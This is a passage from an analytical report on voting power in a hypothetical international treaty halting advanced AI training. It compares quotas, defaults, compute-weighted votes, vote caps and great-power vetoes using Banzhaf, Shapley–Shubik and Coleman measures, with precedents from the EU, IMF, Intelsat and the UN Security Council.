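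*Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) gives the rule for finding the dual of a weighted vote. If the weights are whole numbers with a total of T and the quota is q, the dual has the same weights and a quota of T − q + 1. With the Council's weights, lifting a halt would take 12 of the 17 votes. If the treaty instead required 12 votes to renew the halt, any states with 17 − 12 + 1 = 6 votes could end it by refusing. This quota of 6 is below half the votes, but that causes no problem here because the treaty puts only renewal to a vote.

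Every case in which a member is decisive under one default corresponds to a case in which it is decisive under the other. France, for example, is decisive on lifting a halt when the other states in favour have between 8 and 11 votes. If each of the other states reverses its position, those in favour of ending the halt have between 2 and 5 of the others' 13 votes, and France's four votes bring the total to at least 6. France is therefore decisive under the renewal rule as well. The same pairing works for every member, so no member's number of decisive cases, Banzhaf measure or Banzhaf index changes with the default.

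The Shapley–Shubik index also stays the same. If s members come before France in the original case, n − s − 1 come before it in the reversed one, and swapping these two numbers leaves s! × (n − s − 1)! unchanged. Both *On the inverse power index problem* (2012) and *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) state the general result that each index gives the same values for a rule and its dual.

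The number of winning coalitions does change, from W to 2^n − W, or from 14 to 50 in the Council. This swaps the values of each member's power to prevent the end of the halt and its power to initiate it. France's power to prevent drops from 71% to 20%, and its power to initiate rises from 20% to 71%.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices therefore cannot show whether a rule favours keeping a halt or ending it. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) treats this property as an axiom for power indices, requiring a member's power to be the same whether one counts winning coalitions or blocking ones. The axiom is reasonable if the aim is to compare members with each other, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to sign, since that government presumably cares whether it has more influence over keeping a halt or ending one.

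Some rules are their own duals, and for them the default makes no difference. An example is [51; 49, 49, 2], where any two of the three members win. Whether the vote is to lift the halt or to renew it, the side with two members gets its way. Such a rule has a power to act of exactly one half. The default matters most under unanimity. With ten parties, a halt that needs all ten votes to end does so in only one of the 1,024 possible divisions, while a halt that needs all ten votes to continue ends in all but one. Each party has a Banzhaf index of 10% in both cases.

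### A default that the European Union reversed

In 2011 the European Union reversed the default for most sanctions against euro-area countries under its pact on government deficits. Under the ordinary procedure, a sanction would need a qualified majority in the Council, meaning about 74% of the weighted votes. Under the new rules, called reverse qualified majority voting, the Commission recommends a sanction, which takes effect unless a qualified majority votes against it before a deadline. According to an EU memorandum that Antonakakis and colleagues quote, the purpose was to make it "very difficult for member states to form a blocking majority".

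The 17 euro countries had 213 votes, and the quota was 157. Under the reversed rule, states with 57 votes could therefore save a recommendation by declining to oppose it. Antonakakis and colleagues calculated Coleman's power to prevent under both procedures. For France, Germany and Italy it fell from 84.6% to 5.6%, and for Malta from 9.8% to 0.7%. Each value fell by a factor of 15, as duality predicts. Only one coalition in 16 was winning under the ordinary rule, so 15 in 16 were winning under the reversed one. Each country's share of the votes and Banzhaf index stayed the same.

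A similar change could be hard to spot in a halt treaty's wording. Suppose a clause extends the halt every year unless states with 70% of the votes object. This is the same rule as a permanent halt that 70% of the votes can lift, even though it sounds like a renewal clause. If the clause instead extends the halt each year only when states with 70% of the votes approve, it is the dual of the first rule, and states with 31% of the votes could end the halt by withholding approval.

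### The IMF at 50% and at 85%

The IMF is the best-studied large body with weighted votes. Each member country has one governor on its Board of Governors. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 units of its subscription, the sum it commits to the Fund. (The IMF calls the subscription a quota, which is unrelated to the quota of a vote.) Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, and some important ones need 85%.

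Petróczy based her calculations on the weights after the latest increase in subscriptions. The table gives a selection of her results. The last column follows from them, for the reason given below the table.

| Member | Share of votes | Banzhaf index, 50% quota | Banzhaf index, 85% quota | Power to prevent, 85% quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% | 100% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% | over 99% |
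| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% | over 99% |
| Italy | 3.02% | 2.78% | 2.81% | 97% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 2.05% | 2.58% | 89% |
| Australia | 1.33% | 1.23% | 1.92% | 66% |
| Luxembourg | 0.29% | 0.27% | 0.48% | 17% |

At a 50% quota the United States has considerably more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs. At 85% its power index falls to that of Japan. This is odd, because only the United States can block a proposal alone at that quota. The remaining members have 83.51% of the votes without the United States, compared with 93.86% without Japan.

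Power to prevent helps to explain the result. Nothing passes at 85% without the United States, so it is decisive in every winning coalition and its power to prevent is exactly 1. Any other member's power to prevent is therefore its index divided by the US index. For Brazil this is 2.58/2.90, or 89%. Brazil can be decisive only in winning coalitions that have less than its 2.22% of the votes to spare, so at least 89% of all winning coalitions clear the quota by less than 2.22 percentage points.

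The reason is that random coalitions hardly ever reach 85%, and those that do rarely go much beyond it. Similarly, if 100 coins are tossed, about 83% of the outcomes with at least 85 heads have exactly 85, because each further head makes the outcome several times rarer. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz 2016) gives an exact count of the IMF's winning coalitions at the 85% threshold. With the weights of early 2016, there were about 4.5 × 10^51, or one in 87,000 of all possible coalitions. The US share of the votes was unusually high at the time, at 23%, because members were still paying for an increase in subscriptions. With the weights of 2015, when the US share was close to today's, the paper's counts imply roughly one in 430,000.

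When a coalition has almost no votes to spare, it needs nearly all its large members. The US index of 2.90% means that an average winning coalition has about 34 decisive members (1 divided by 0.029). The United States is always one of them, but the index divides the credit among them all. Petróczy explains the decline by saying that more coalitions can win without the United States as the quota rises, but this cannot be right at 85%, because no coalition can win without the United States at that quota.

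Japan's position is still much weaker than that of the United States. Japan can defeat a proposal that needs 85% of the votes only if other members with nearly 9% also oppose it. The coin-toss model makes such opposition look almost certain, because nearly all the coalitions it generates are already missing close to 15% of the votes. The Banzhaf index therefore gives almost no weight to the case where every government but one favours lifting a halt. In that case, the halt continues if the United States is the exception but ends if Japan is.

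The Shapley–Shubik index distinguishes the United States from Japan because it gives more weight to near-unanimous votes. With the 2015 weights and an 85% quota, Kurz found a Banzhaf index of 2.851% for both countries, but Shapley–Shubik values of 18.9% for the United States and 6.5% for Japan. Petróczy had set the Shapley–Shubik index aside, arguing that it tends to understate the largest member's influence in bodies of this kind, but at an 85% quota the Banzhaf index understates that influence instead.

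Even the Shapley–Shubik index would not show whether the United States can block proposals or pass them alone. The dual of the 85% rule has a quota just above 15%, so the United States could pass any proposal alone, yet duality gives it the same 2.90% and the same Shapley–Shubik value. Kurz's calculations for every quota from 0 to 100% fit this. The five largest members had almost equal Banzhaf indices at quotas above 85% and below 15%.

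### Choosing the quota

Petróczy proposes adjusting the quota to bring members' power closer to the weights they agreed on. The quota is easier to change than the weights, which usually depend on economic data or a hard-won agreement. She compared the Banzhaf indices with the weights in several ways. The sum of the absolute differences was smallest at a quota of 59%. A distance measure that emphasizes large differences was smallest at 58%, as was the largest ratio between any member's power and its weight. At 58%, the US has a Banzhaf index of 16.93% and 16.49% of the votes, and no member's index differs from its weight by more than about 3%. A general formula for the best quota, related to the Penrose square-root rule, gives a similar 61%.

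The drawback of a higher quota is a lower power to act. With a quota of just over 50%, about half of all coalitions are winning, compared with 26.2% at a quota of 58% and 23.3% at 59%.

The close match between power and weight also hides a large change in what the United States can do. Treating the combined yes votes of the other 190 members as a bell curve (a normal approximation) reproduces Petróczy's figures for the power to act to within about a tenth of a percentage point. At a 58% quota, a coalition that includes the United States needs another 41.5% of the votes. That is almost half of what the others have, so about 51% of such coalitions win. Without the United States, the others need 58 of their 83.5 percentage points, and only about 1% of coalitions reach that total. These two winning rates give approximate values for Coleman's measures.

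| Quota | US Banzhaf index | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.26% | about 50% | about 75% | about 75% |
| 58% | 16.93% | 26.2% | about 96% | about 34% |
| 85% | 2.90% | below 0.01% | 100% | below 0.01% |

As the quota rises, the US index falls and its power to prevent grows. If the United States chose a quota by its index alone, it would ask for one near 50%, where the index is highest. That might be a good choice if it wanted to be able to end a halt. To be sure of keeping one, it would need a quota above 83.51%, where its index is no higher than Japan's.

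The matching quota favors whichever outcome takes effect when the vote fails. If lifting a halt requires 58% of the votes, 26% of divisions end it, whereas if renewing it requires 58%, 74% of divisions end it. By duality, every member's Banzhaf index is the same in both cases, and so equally close to its weight.

In a halt treaty the quota may also be harder to adjust than Petróczy suggests. A member has a veto whenever the quota is greater than the combined share of all the others, so a state with 40% of the votes has one at any quota above 60%. Governments will notice when a small change in the quota removes their veto, and will bargain over the quota as hard as over the weights. There is no reason to expect smaller members to agree on 58% either, because changing the quota affects their power in different ways. Petróczy found that the indices of medium-sized countries such as Norway rise,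 dip and rise again as the quota increases, while Iceland's has a single peak at a high quota.

### Whether a halt should be hard to lift

Writers on voting power usually treat a low power to act as a defect. Coleman's analysis found that the original voting rules left the United Nations Security Council "nearly immobilized", and that enlarging the council made it even harder to act. Petróczy cites the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the 85% requirement severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. Antonakakis and colleagues call the power to act "efficiency", a term that implies more of it is better.

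One can argue that letting a few states block the repeal of a halt is a defect. The parties adopt a halt because they don't yet know how to train advanced systems safely, but they may learn how. If a few states then block repeal, everyone loses the benefits of the technology, and those states may be acting to hold back their rivals. Governments that foresee this will hesitate to join. Those that have joined can still withdraw, so if the parties cannot end the halt by vote, it may end through a series of withdrawals, without any agreed safeguards for what comes next.

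The opposite case is that parties who keep a halt a year too long lose a year of benefits but can vote again, whereas they may not be able to undo the harm of lifting it too early. If lifting it by mistake would do a hundred times as much harm as a year's needless delay, the parties should lift the halt only if they are more than 99% confident that doing so is safe. A low power to act does at least make it unlikely that a halt will end while opinion is divided.

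As an example of the harm inaction can do, Coleman attributed the difficulty of restraining public nuisances, such as water pollution, to a group's low power to act. If dangerous AI training is the nuisance and a halt stands until the group votes to lift it, low power to act protects the halt. If the halt lapses unless renewed, the group has to act again at every renewal, and low power to act makes the halt harder to keep. A high quota therefore serves caution only when the halt stands until lifted. Negotiators who copy the IMF's 85% requirement because it sounds cautious, and apply it to renewal, would make the halt easier to end, which is close to the opposite of what they wanted.

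However, a high quota is an imperfect substitute for confidence, because states may vote for reasons other than the evidence. States with 85% of the votes might favour lifting for commercial reasons while the danger remained, and a state that was behind in AI might refuse after the danger had passed. The power to act also does not predict how often proposals will pass. According to Antonakakis and colleagues, the Council of the European Union had a power to act of 21.9% in 1958 and only 2.0% between 2007 and 2014. Under the Shapley–Shubik index's assumption that every number of yes votes is equally likely, the chance that a proposal passes fell only from 35% to 27.5%. Governments also settle most of their disagreements before the Council votes. Coleman warned that an analysis of the rules does not provide a basis for predicting behaviour.

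On balance, a low power to act seems defensible for lifting a halt, provided that the halt continues by default and the consequences of withdrawal are serious enough to keep members in. It is much harder to defend for decisions that tighten the halt. The training limit will have to come down as algorithms improve, and if any change to it required 85% of the votes, a few states could block reductions and so weaken the halt. The treaty could require 85% of the votes to raise the limit and a simple majority to lower it. This would not change the voting weights, but it would give states that fear being trapped in an ever stricter halt a reason not to join.

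## Votes weighted by computing power

IMF members have votes roughly in proportion to the money they commit to the Fund. The closest equivalent for a halt would be computing power, because the states with the most chips would give up the most by stopping and could do the most harm by cheating. No published proposal for a halt appears to weight votes this way, so the rule is hypothetical.

Existing proposals use computing power to define what a halt forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four give a training limit, between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and the other four concentrate on verification and leave the figure open. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits computation only because nobody can yet predict a system's abilities with confidence before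 it is trained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its version a "Compute Pause Button". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would also let only states with certified regulation import the most advanced chips, as an incentive. Agreements like these would need records of who has how many chips, and negotiators could use the same records to weight votes.

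The argument for weighting votes by computing power is the usual one for weighted votes: a state that could train frontier systems alone won't join a body that can outvote it. But the state with the most chips also has the strongest commercial reason to resume training. And if the weights follow current holdings, a state can gain votes by buying chips during the halt, which would make a later breach more dangerous. Fixing the weights on the day of signature would avoid this, but they would become outdated.

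### Estimates of compute shares

Chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers usually count them in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak performance as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. The world's AI chips amounted to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The research institute Epoch AI published the newest estimates of national shares in October 2026. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The method relies on customs records and works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The same news report puts the US share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone.

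These figures assign each chip to the country it reached, regardless of who owns or uses it. They cover only chips added since 2022, but older chips would probably add little to the total because world capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since then.

Earlier estimates counted large computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) analysed a dataset of these clusters and their owners. A split often repeated since then gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else 5%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) credits these figures to Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns in a note that the Chinese cluster data cover only verified systems and should count as a lower bound. If the 15% came from those data, as seems likely, the lower bound for China is higher than the newer estimate, so the two methods evidently measure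 different things.

### A council of seven states

The older figures are convenient for an illustration. Suppose a halt has seven parties. The United States has 75 votes, China has 15 and five other states have 2 each:

[q; 75, 15, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2]

The 2% state's share is close to that of India, which has 1.6% of the world's AI computing power according to the Indian news outlet ABP Live. The other six members can vote in 64 ways, and the table shows in how many of these each member is decisive. Dividing that number by 64 gives the member's Banzhaf measure.

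| Quota | Votes the US needs from others | US decisive | China decisive | Each 2% state decisive | Banzhaf index: US, China, each 2% state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–75 | none | 64 | 0 | 0 | 100%, 0, 0 |
| 76–77 | 1–2 | 63 | 1 | 1 | 91.3%, 1.4%, 1.4% |
| 78–79 | 3–4 | 58 | 6 | 4 | 69.0%, 7.1%, 4.8% |
| 80–81 | 5–6 | 48 | 16 | 6 | 51.1%, 17.0%, 6.4% |
| 82–83 | 7–8 | 38 | 26 | 4 | 45.2%, 31.0%, 4.8% |
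| 84–85 | 9–10 | 33 | 31 | 1 | 47.8%, 44.9%, 1.4% |
| 86–90 | 11–15 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 50%, 50%, 0 |
| 91–92 | 16–17 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 46.3%, 46.3%, 1.5% |
| 93–94 | 18–19 | 26 | 26 | 4 | 36.1%, 36.1%, 5.6% |
| 95–96 | 20–21 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 25.8%, 25.8%, 9.7% |
| 97–98 | 22–23 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 18.8%, 18.8%, 12.5% |
| 99–100 | 24–25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14.3% each |

At any quota up to 75, the United States is a dictator and the other six members are null players. This includes a simple majority and a two-thirds majority, the two quotas that negotiators would probably think of first. (Quotas from 26 to 50 matter only if the treaty puts renewal to the vote, so that a minority can end the halt.)

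With a quota of 76 or 77 votes, the United States needs the support of any one other state. China's 15 votes then give it no more power than another state's 2, because each of these states is decisive only when the United States votes yes and everyone else votes no.

The pattern at higher quotas is easier to see if one sets the United States aside. The other six have 25 votes between them, so nothing passes without US support. Once the United States votes yes, the others in effect hold a second vote among themselves, with a quota equal to whatever the United States lacks. At a quota of 80 it lacks 5 votes, and the second vote is

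[5; 15, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2]

China alone or any three of the small states together can supply the 5 votes. At quotas from 86 to 90, the United States lacks 11 to 15 votes. The small states have only 10 in total, so China becomes a dictator within this second vote, and only the two large states affect the outcome.

The three kinds of member would therefore want different quotas. The United States would want 75 or less, and China would want something between 86 and 90. A small state is decisive most often at 80 or 81, and equally often at 95 or 96, where hardly anything passes. Raising the quota from 80 to 86 would take away all the small states' influence, even though the United States would need more support.

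### Who could keep the halt at a quota of 80

A quota of 80 looks like a reasonable compromise in this council. At that quota, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the United States 64.3%, China 14.3% and each small state 4.3%. The US figure is higher than its Banzhaf index of 51.1% because the United States is decisive whenever nearly all the others want to lift the halt, and the Shapley–Shubik index gives those cases more weight than the Banzhaf index does.

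Coleman's measures are more informative about who could keep a halt in force. The United States belongs to all 48 winning coalitions, so its power to prevent is 1. China's is 16/48, or one third, and each small state's is 6/48, or one eighth.

If the halt stands until a vote lifts it, the United States can therefore maintain it alone. China needs three of the five small states to vote no with it, which leaves the yes side with at most 79 votes. Even together, the five small states can't block a vote to lift the halt, because the United States and China have 90 votes. A small state that joins because it fears training will resume too soon is relying on either the United States' caution or an understanding with China.

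Ending the halt is harder for everyone, since 80 of the 128 possible coalitions lose. The power to initiate is 60% for the United States, 20% for China and 7.5% for each small state. These figures may understate how easily the United States could find support. It needs only China or three of the five small states. If one small state refuses, the United States can easily turn to another, so no small state could demand much in return for its vote.

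If the treaty instead required 80 votes to renew the halt, the United States could end it alone by withholding its votes. Under either rule, the largest holder of chips can block the vote and so secure whichever outcome the treaty sets as the default.

### The general rule and the newest shares

The dominance of the United States in this example doesn't depend on the number of other members. Let w be a member's share of the votes and q the quota, also as a share. The member can pass a proposal alone if w is at least q. The others have 1 − w between them, so they cannot pass a proposal without the member if 1 − w is less than q. A dictator satisfies both conditions:

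1 − w < q ≤ w

A member with a share w of the votes can block alone whenever the quota q is greater than 1 − w. If q is also greater than w, the member has a veto but is not a dictator. A member with half the votes or less cannot be a dictator under any quota, because 1 − w is then at least as large as w. A member with more than half is always a dictator under a simple majority.

Epoch AI's cumulative figure gives the United States a 72% share, which makes it a dictator at quotas above 28% and up to 72%. Epoch AI's figure for the first half of 2026 is 78%, which widens the range to quotas above 22% and up to 78%. With a two-thirds quota, the United States could lift the halt alone on either figure, or on the older one of 75%. With a 75% quota, it would need a partner only on the cumulative figure.

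The newer shares also change China's position. In the council of seven, China has more votes than the five small states combined, so there is a range of quotas at which only the two large states matter. On Epoch AI's figures, China has about 10% and the rest of the world about 18%. With the rest of the world's votes, the United States could then reach any quota up to about 90% without China, and there would be no quota at which it needed China and nobody else.

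In a second illustration, the United States has 72 votes, China 10 and nine other states 2 each. To reach a quota of 80, the United States needs China or any four of the nine small states. Among the 1,024 ways the others can vote, the United States is decisive in 894, China in 130 and each small state in 56. China's power to prevent falls from one third to about one seventh, and a small state's from one eighth to about one sixteenth. If the United States had 78 votes, it would need only 2 more, and China would again have no more power than a state with 2% of the votes.

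### Whose chips count

China's share is the most disputed of these figures, and the counting method could determine whether China has a veto. Suppose a US company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. The chips add to Malaysia's weight if votes are based on location, to the US weight if they are based on ownership, and to China's if they are based on use. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign computing supplies two fifths of China's total.

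Weighting votes by ownership of computing power would favour the United States even if other countries hosted many more data centres. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI has also found that the leading developers do not use most of the world's AI chips, so total holdings are only a rough guide to who could break a halt.

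A government may not control the chips for which it would receive votes. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps countries' positions in the AI supply chain by where companies have their headquarters and by where production takes place. Swiss companies have links to nine positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. For votes on a halt, the chips' location seems the better basis, since the host government can at least send inspectors and cut off the electricity.

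China's share also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch AI's ownership data, puts it at 11.5% by the chips' electrical power but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Counting chips would raise it to about 18%. The next table applies the rule for a veto to each method.

| What the votes would follow | China's share | China has a veto at quotas above |
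|---|---|---|
| Performance of the chips its companies own | about 5% | 95% |
| Performance of the chips that reached China since 2022 | about 10% | 90% |
| Electrical power of the chips its companies own | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Older estimate of frontier computing power | 15% | 85% |
| Performance, including computing rented abroad | about 16% | 84% |
| Number of chips that reached China since 2022 | about 18% | 82% |

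The 16% figure is a rough calculation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including those it reaches remotely, which is 16% of Stanford HAI's world total. The estimate and the world total may not refer to the same date. ChinaTalk reached similar estimates from chip supply and from chip demand, but it is confident only that the result is right to within a factor of ten, which is far too imprecise for a voting weight. At an 85% quota, China would have a veto under two of the six methods and just miss one under a third, the older estimate of exactly 15%.

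States would also have reasons to misreport. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. To get votes for these chips, China would have to admit to having them. Trade records alone can't establish how many chips were smuggled. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A halt gives states a reason to hide chips, though weighting votes by compute would give them a reason to declare some. But a state that planned to cheat would probably value the hidden chips more than the votes.

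The United States would have a further advantage if votes depended on how much computing power each state used. In November 2026 it issued an export rule that caps the computing power Chinese companies can rent, and that cap would reduce China's votes. Few states would accept a formula that lets another member reduce their votes by regulation.

### Intelsat as a precedent

Intelsat, the satellite organisation discussed earlier, is the nearest precedent for a body in which one technological leader had most of the votes. Its 1964 interim agreements weighted votes by expected use of the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial US share as 60.1%.

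The counting method favoured the United States. The negotiators estimated use from international telephone traffic, but they also counted domestic traffic over more than 2,000 kilometres, which added calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A compute formula would offer similar opportunities. A large state could gain more from a minor rule for counting rented chips than from arguing at length over the quota.

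With 60.1% of the votes, the United States would have been a dictator under a simple majority. The extra 12.5% prevented this for fourteen kinds of important decision. The later reduction to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, applied only to some of them, such as budgets, contracts and launches. The United States therefore had a veto on these matters but needed an ally to pass anything. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

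The agreements also limited how far the US share could fall. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, but 83% of the initial 60.1% share is 49.9%. (An initial share of 61% would give 50.6%.) The difference matters because a member with just under half the votes isn't a dictator under a simple majority.

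If the requirement is the largest member's votes plus a fixed amount, that member can never become a dictator, whatever happens to its share or to the method of counting. An ordinary quota doesn't guarantee this. In the council of seven, a quota of 80 and a rule of "US votes plus 5" are initially the same. If the US share later rises to 78%, the quota requires only 2 votes from other members, but "US votes plus 5" still requires 5.

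The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, reduced US influence considerably. They capped the US share at 40% regardless of use, and moved management from the US company COMSAT to Intelsat itself over several years. According to Forethought, a substantive decision on the Board of Governors needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors. With 40%, the United States could have blocked any two-thirds vote by itself, but the second route allowed a proposal to pass if all the other governors supported it.

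Forethought has since used Intelsat as the model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. In its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), votes follow equity, and the United States gets 52%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including the release of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. In the proposal's words, other states would have "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions".

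Even this influence could shrink, because companies may buy part of the 23% of equity reserved for later investors, but only countries can vote. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only votes that members can cast, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. Only the founders' vote would then constrain it. If all nine states suggested in the proposal joined as founders, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight.

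Members of this project would also stop training frontier models outside it, so the plan contains a kind of halt. The plan is still a poor guide to a vote on lifting a halt. Intelsat's members needed a majority to launch satellites, so a failed vote meant no launch. The United States wanted the project to go ahead and needed other countries to build ground stations. Under a halt that stands until lifted, a failed vote keeps the leading state from using its advantage. Intelsat also began without its main rival, the Soviet Union, whereas a halt without China would have little value. The precedent does show that a dominant state may accept limits on its votes, but the United States accepted them as part of a project it wanted.

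### Capping the largest share

The simplest remedy for dominance is to cap each member's share of the votes. With a cap of half or less, no member is a dictator at any quota. To remove vetoes as well, the cap must be low enough that the other members can reach the quota without the largest one. At a two-thirds quota, this means a cap of one third.

A cap slightly below half can do very little to limit the largest member's power. In ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, Europe has 45.6% of the votes and six other members have 9.1% each. ITER requires unanimity on many questions, so applying a simple majority rule here is again only an illustration. Under that rule, Europe would need only one partner to pass a proposal, while passing one without Europe would take all six other members. Europe would be decisive in 62 of 64 cases and each other member in 2.

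The treaty must also specify what happens to the votes above the cap. Suppose the council of seven adopts Intelsat's cap of 40%, which takes 35 votes from the United States. If the other members receive them in proportion to their compute shares, China's votes rise from 15 to 36 and each small state's from 2 to 4.8. If they receive equal amounts, China gets about 20.8 votes and each small state about 7.8. The table shows the results, along with two rules that add a majority of states.

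| Rule for the council of seven | US decisive | China decisive | Each small state decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, simple majority or two thirds | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% cap, proportional shares, simple majority | 32 | 32 | 12 |
| 40% cap, proportional shares, two thirds | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 40% cap, equal shares, simple majority | 52 | 12 | 8 |
| 40% cap, equal shares, two thirds | 37 | 25 | 5 |
| No cap, simple majority of votes and four of seven states | 42 | 10 | 10 |
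| No cap, 85% of votes and four of seven states | 27 | 25 | 5 |

Proportional redistribution, the obvious choice, makes China as powerful as the United States under a simple majority, even though China has only a fifth as many chips. At a two-thirds quota, it also gives both countries a veto and makes the small states null players again, because the United States and all five small states together have only 64 votes, which is short of the quota. Small states might campaign for a cap and then find that all the power it releases goes to China.

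Equal redistribution avoids this, but the United States might then ask why six states should receive votes that have nothing to do with compute. Giving every member some basic votes, as the World Bank does, would be a milder way to do the same thing. If 5% of all votes were basic votes, the United States would still have about 72% of the total in the council of seven and would remain a dictator at a two-thirds quota. Taking square roots of compute shares would narrow the gap between the United States and the other members much further.

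### A second majority of states

The other remedy keeps the weights and also requires a majority of states. Other bodies with weighted votes have used such rules. According to Forethought, amending the charter of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, takes three fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. In Intelsat's Assembly after 1973, a proposal needed either two thirds of the states with two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states regardless of investment.

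If the council of seven requires a simple majority of votes and the support of four of the seven states, the United States needs any three of the other six to join it. It is decisive in 42 of 64 cases, and each of the others in 10. China has no advantage over a small state, because the United States and any three others have at least 81 votes. Raising the quota from 51 votes to 81 would not change any of these results. China's extra chips begin to matter at a quota of 82, and at 85 China is decisive almost as often as the United States.

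A majority of states is a more demanding condition in a large treaty. Suppose a halt has 190 parties, the United States has 75% of the votes, and lifting the halt takes a simple majority of votes and 96 states. To lift it, the United States then needs the support of 95 of the other 189 states, which it gets in exactly half of the ways they can vote. Each other state is decisive in about 2.9% of cases, a small share because there are so many states, compared with none under the weighted vote alone.

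The double majority protects both sides against an early end to the halt. The United States can't lift it alone, and the other 189 states can't lift it without the United States, because they have only a quarter of the weighted votes. But the rule doesn't help a state that wants to end the halt after the danger has passed, and 95 states with hardly any chips could keep it in force. The protection also depends on the halt continuing unless states vote to lift it. If the treaty instead required both majorities to renew the halt, the United States could end it alone, and so could any 95 states.

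The US veto seems much less of a problem than the US's power to lift the halt alone. A veto can delay the benefits of AI, perhaps for years, but a dictator could restart training against the judgement of every other party. An Intelsat-style rule, which requires the US votes plus a fixed additional share, is probably the easiest remedy for Washington to accept, but US allies hold enough of the remaining chips that it might never have to persuade anyone else. Requiring a majority of states would take broader agreement, so it would be harder to negotiate.

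## Votes weighted by great-power status

Negotiators could give privileges to particular states by name instead of counting chips. The best-known model is the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have held their status since 1945. Two published draft treaties for an AI halt also favour named great powers, in very different ways.

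### A seat, extra votes and a veto

A great power may have a permanent seat on the deciding body, more votes than other members, or a veto. These privileges are easy to confuse because the Security Council combines permanent seats with vetoes, though it gives no member extra votes.

A permanent seat gives a member no extra voting power within a sitting council. Suppose 15 members have one vote each and any nine votes pass a proposal. Each member, permanent or elected, is decisive when exactly eight of the other 14 vote yes, which happens in 3,003 of the 16,384 possible combinations of their votes. Permanent members gain their advantage over time, because they are always on the council. If a halt had 190 parties, the 185 without permanent seats would share ten elected seats, and each would sit on the council about 5% of the time on average.

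Extra votes and vetoes change the power of sitting members. In the next table, each permanent member has three extra votes, and the quota stays at 60% of all votes.

| Privilege of the five permanent members | Permanent member decisive | Elected member decisive | Banzhaf index: permanent, elected | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent seat only (9 of 15 votes) | 3,003 | 3,003 | 6.7%, 6.7% | 30.4% |
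| Three votes each (15 of 25 votes) | 4,678 | 1,530 | 12.1%, 4.0% | 30.0% |
| Veto (9 of 15 votes, with all five) | 848 | 84 | 16.7%, 1.65% | 2.6% |

With three votes each, the permanent members have about three times the power of the others, and none of them can block a proposal alone. With vetoes, they have ten times the power of the others. But vetoes reduce the number of cases in which each permanent member is decisive from 3,003 to 848, because any of the other four can now block a proposal. A permanent member's power to prevent rises from 30% to 100%, while its power to initiate falls from 13% to under 3%. A government that mainly wants to be able to end a halt therefore has reason to hesitate before demanding a veto that its rivals will also get.

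A veto added to any weighted vote can be rewritten as extra votes for its holder and a higher quota. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) gives the Security Council's rule as a quota of 39, with seven votes for each permanent member and one for each elected member. The five permanent members together have 35 votes and need four more. Without one of them, the other 14 members have only 38. A treaty could therefore contain five vetoes without using the word, and a reader who looked only at vote shares would see 15.6% for each permanent member.

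### Power in the Security Council

A Security Council resolution on anything except procedure passes if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. If members can only vote yes or no, it needs yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members.

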